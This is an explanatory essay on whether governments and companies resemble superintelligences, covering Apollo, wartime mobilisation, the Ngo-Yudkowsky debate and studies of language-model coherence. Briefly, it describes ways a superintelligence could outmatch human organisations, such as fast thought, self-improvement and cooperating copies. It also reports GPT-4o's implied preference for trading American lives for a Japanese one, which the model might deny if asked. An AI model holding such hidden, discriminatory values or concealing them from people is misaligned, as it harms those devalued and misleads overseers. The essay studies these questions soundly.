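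The argument also doesn't support two stronger conclusions that people sometimes draw from it: that states are not agents, and that they are not dangerous. Humans are not efficient either, so if inefficiency ruled out agency, no human would be an agent. Inefficient states can also be dangerous. Lysenko's biology helped to cause a famine because it was false and a powerful state acted on it. A government with nuclear weapons and a confused chain of command is more frightening than one that knows exactly what it wants, at least if it wants to survive.

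### Companies as superintelligences

People make a similar claim about companies, which pursue profit and can do things no individual could. Some conclude that companies are the real threat, and others that superintelligence can't be so bad, since people already live with it. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rejects both conclusions and divides tasks by how well they split into parts.

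The work of designing an airliner is easy to divide. Boeing can give the wings to one team and the electronics to another, and the result is far better than anything a single Boeing engineer could design. Strategy is hard to divide in this way. If Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have hired a very strong player, but the rest of its staff would have added little, and it would probably have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet with advice from strong young players.

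Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the quality of people's ideas for solving a problem has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a company always picks the best idea.

| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |

Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller improvement than the last. The table also makes the company look better than it is, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas, and managers do not always recognise the best one and may reject it as a mistake.

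AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind, which achieves more by combining many minds. They don't have superhuman speed, since no number of employees could play great chess at one second a move. They also don't have superhuman quality of thought, because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

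Governments fit this pattern well. They can carry out a census or produce a national weather forecast, which no individual could do alone. But a cabinet's foreign policy is seldom much better than what its ablest minister could devise, and it may be a good deal worse if that minister has little influence. On yes-or-no questions, a majority of ministers can be right more often than any one of them. Voting can therefore improve a group's judgment of a plan, though someone still has to come up with the plan.

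Companies are not efficient at pursuing profit. According to Arbital, a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake. Traders may have known about the mistake for years without being able to correct it. Governments can provide the same kind of evidence. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Traders could not change the budget, but they could sell the pound, and it fell. When a new chancellor cancelled most of the cuts three weeks later, the pound rose and government borrowing became cheaper the same day.

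Arbital also lists ways in which a superintelligence could be more dangerous than a company. It could think much faster, improve how it thinks, and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. A company is made up of people, most of whom would refuse to help kill everyone, and who have to fear prosecution by a government. Fear of prosecution restrains governments less, because the officials who order a crime may control the police, and the rival states that could punish them may be unwilling to fight. Governments are still limited by the speed of human thought and by the need for many people to obey, so they too differ from a superintelligence, though less than companies do.

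### What inefficient governments have done

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that the argument about companies missed the point. His comment on Arbital's entry called superintelligence in this sense "a sufficient condition for lots of interesting phenomena" but said that almost nothing requires it. A system can be economically valuable or hard to control even if people can still see some of its mistakes. Christiano thought it reasonable to ask about a "value alignment problem for organizations", the problem of getting an organisation to pursue the goals its founders or members intended, and expected many solutions for AI to apply to organisations as well.

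The Apollo programme is a good test of this reply. In May 1961, when only one American had been to space, for fifteen minutes, President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. About 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak, and two astronauts landed in July 1969.

NASA was not efficient on its way to the Moon landing. In 1961 most of its planners wanted either to land one large spacecraft on the Moon or to assemble the spacecraft in orbit around the Earth. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, argued for leaving the main ship in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander, a plan that would need a much smaller rocket. Houbolt bypassed several superiors to make his case, and NASA adopted the plan in July 1962. Until then, NASA was inefficient relative to one of its own engineers. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal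 on the ground. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, which the crew had complained about.

American mobilisation in the Second World War is an even stronger case, because the mistakes were larger. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. But in 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan found that the armed forces were planning to buy more than the country could produce. It could have carried out the plans for ships, tanks or aircraft separately, but not all of them together. The Army's head of supply angrily rejected the analysis, but that autumn the military chiefs cut their plans for 1943 from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

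The US Navy also held a plainly false belief that mattered to its goals, namely that its submarines' torpedo worked properly. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, often failed to explode, and sometimes bounced off its target. When captains reported problems, the Navy's ordnance bureau blamed them, until officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured the depth of the holes. The Navy did not fix the remaining faults until the autumn of 1943, when American submarines had been fighting with the torpedo for almost two years.

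Both cases support Christiano. A state can reach the Moon or defeat two empires while holding contradictory plans and false beliefs, because it has enough resources to survive many of its mistakes and eventually notices the worst ones. Like the Soviet bomb project, both efforts had a clear goal and a test whose result nobody could dispute for long, so they are evidence about governments at their best. Poor coordination can still decide who wins. The Soviet Union divided its own Moon programme between rival designers, started late and spent less, and its giant rocket failed on all four launches.

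Someone replied to Christiano on the same page that the idea of efficiency is useful for ruling out some bad predictions. If people can think of a better plan than the one predicted for an efficient machine, the prediction is probably wrong. The respondent conceded that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusions.

Because governments are inefficient, nobody can rule out a policy on the ground that a better one exists. An analyst in 1961 who reasoned that NASA would never choose direct landing, because a small lander was cheaper, would have been wrong about what NASA was planning that year. Predicting a government requires knowing both its goals and which alternatives its officials have thought of. An efficient agent would be easier to predict in this respect, although its strategies might be beyond anything the analyst could imagine.

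### Two lessons from Covid

People who agree that governments are inefficient can still disagree about what governments will do. The AI researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, in an online conversation they later published, when Ngo asked how governments would respond to AGI. Yudkowsky has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Ngo was more hopeful.

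Yudkowsky replied that one simple guess was that governments wouldn't react, and would prepare for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007 before anyone defaulted. If they did react, he expected "a flabbergasting level of incompetence", in some specific way that nobody could foresee. His example was American testing for Covid in February 2020, when the Centers for Disease Control sent laboratories faulty test kits. Many hospitals could have made their own, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not let them use these without its authorisation until the end of the month, while the virus was spreading.

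Ngo answered that somebody could instead conclude from the pandemic that governments are very willing to restrict new technologies, at enormous expense, to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Ngo's point was that Yudkowsky seemed to be choosing the most pessimistic interpretation available, not that governments would in fact act this way.

Yudkowsky objected that Ngo's description didn't fit the facts. He said that the hospitals' methods were well established, and that the FDA was guarding against a few bad results while the official tests were also giving bad results. He argued that governments so willing to restrict dangerous technology should have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious, but they had not. Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would impose lockdowns more severe than any before.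 Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen them or even realised they were an option.

The lockdowns are the stronger evidence for Ngo's case. They show that governments will accept huge costs, but they came after people had started dying in large numbers. The ban on hospital tests came before most Americans had noticed the danger. This suggests that governments do little until harm is visible, and may then do a great deal. A third response fits neither reading, because in 2020 the American government paid several companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and the first was ready in December. This showed unusual foresight from a government that had blocked useful tests within the same year.

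Yudkowsky's guess that governments won't react predicts little or no preparation for AGI. Ngo's alternative predicts that they will restrict AI even if this is very expensive. Events since 2021 have mostly fallen between the two:

- In spring 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month.
- That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.
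- In 2024 the European Union passed a broad law on AI.
- President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By September 2026 the White House preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.
- In May 2025 Trump stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and ordered stricter rules at home, which is well short of a worldwide ban.

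Yudkowsky's simplest guess was too strong, because governments have reacted. In the same conversation, he suggested that perhaps two governments somewhere would hold a discussion between cabinet officials, fewer than the 28 that have reacted. But he also made a more careful forecast that any single government, such as the American or British one, would probably respond no more effectively than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020. Declarations and short-lived reporting rules don't refute that forecast, because governments had plenty of pandemic plans before 2020 too. Ngo's reading has had less support so far, since no major power has accepted colossal costs to restrict AI. Its best test would be a disaster that people blamed on AI.

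The guess about incompetence is harder to test because almost any disappointing policy would confirm it. Someone who holds this view can expect governments to do worse than they could but can't predict whether they will regulate too much or too little. By contrast, anyone who has read the record of deficit forecasts knows that the next one is likely to be wrong and in which direction.

Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had praised the government's Apollo programme as evidence that creatures which evolved on the savanna could go to the Moon, because the habit of choosing actions for their results extends to new problems. The praise was not for the programme's competence, so Yudkowsky could consistently think that governments handle most new problems badly.

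### Whether capability brings coherence

If agents tend to become more coherent as they become more capable, governments may be contradictory because they aren't very capable, and a superintelligence would have few contradictions. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that agents instead become less coherent as they become more capable, and tested this with a small survey of scientists. Four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and organisations such as companies and governments. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. None of the scientists knew the hypothesis.

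Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, the entities that the first group judged more intelligent were the ones the second group judged less coherent. The raters agreed closely about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the word differently. Sohl-Dickstein also mentions that people may find it harder to understand what clever creatures are doing. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but have goals that are harder to guess.

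The instructions also conflated having many goals with having parts that undermine one another. Either can keep a body from looking like the pursuer of a single goal. A government that runs schools, prisons and lighthouses would have many goals even if every department cooperated perfectly.

A less coherent agent can still be more effective if it has enough capability. Sohl-Dickstein suggests multiplying an agent's total capability by the share that works coherently to estimate its useful work. A parish council with 10 units of capability, 90% of it well directed, gets 9 units of useful work. A national government with 10,000 units that wastes 70% of them gets 3,000. The American war effort in 1942 was likewise both disorganized and powerful.

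The survey measured opinions, and later work by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured behaviour. They gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ among themselves. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Suppose that the right answer is 2 and a model answers four times:

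| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The clearest finding was that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Hägele and colleagues found this even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, much as a government can gain by averaging independent forecasts, but averaging doesn't help with an action that nobody can undo.

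The effect of a model's size was less clear. In one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

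Critics objected to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as almost completely incoherent despite hardly ever being wrong, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain some of the results. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still conclude that making models larger won't remove the problem, and the evidence supports that modest claim.

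The critics' point about wording also applies to governments. A finance ministry whose growth forecasts are always exactly one point too high has no error-incoherence, and anyone can predict its next error. The Soviet Union under Lysenkoism might also have scored very well on this measure.

A third study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found that coherence does rise with capability. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for cycles like the one in the ministry's preferences among rail, road and buses. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. A single numerical ranking of the outcomes also predicted the choices of larger models better than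 those of smaller ones.

Coherent preferences can still be terrible. For example, the preference ranking of one model, GPT-4o, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might well have denied this if asked directly.

Tests that examine the preferences more closely have found less coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, improving the outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it. The largest of three related models met this standard across all seven versions in only 41% of comparisons, and the middle-sized one did so in 54%. When the models could reason before answering, the figures rose to 59% and 74%. The standard is strict, since even one small drop in that likelihood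 counts as failure, but the results give no sign that size alone makes a model more coherent.

*Utility Engineering* relied mainly on models' stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted about 94% of the stated choices of seven recent models, but argued that there is a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. There can be a similar gap between a government's official positions and its spending.

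These studies seem to disagree largely because each measures something different.

| Study | What counts as coherence | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | Seeming to pursue one consistent set of goals | Less coherent |
| Hägele and colleagues | Making the same error every time | Mixed |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Stated choices that fit one ranking | More coherent |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Never choosing an option less after it improves | No steady trend |

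A single health ministry could produce several of these results at once. Its officials might rank any two treatments the same way every time, its computer projects might each fail for a different reason, and an outsider might be unable to tell what the ministry as a whole was trying to achieve. Hiring better statisticians would probably improve the rankings but not the computer projects.

The remaining inconsistencies of language models may have a structure familiar from politics. If a model had one ranking and sometimes departed from it at random, its contradictions would follow a predictable pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that the contradictions did not follow this pattern in any model it tested, and that several rankings predicted the models' choices better than one. A cabinet behaves in the same way when each minister has a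 sensible ranking but different majorities win different votes.

Greater capability should therefore reduce the contradictions that interfere with a task, as extra search did for the chess engines, but leave many others in place. Governments have usually become more capable by taking on new tasks and creating new offices to do them. A government that grows from ten offices to a hundred might do ten times as much, but the number of pairs of offices that could contradict each other rises from 45 to 4,950. Most of those pairs will never have to make a decision together.
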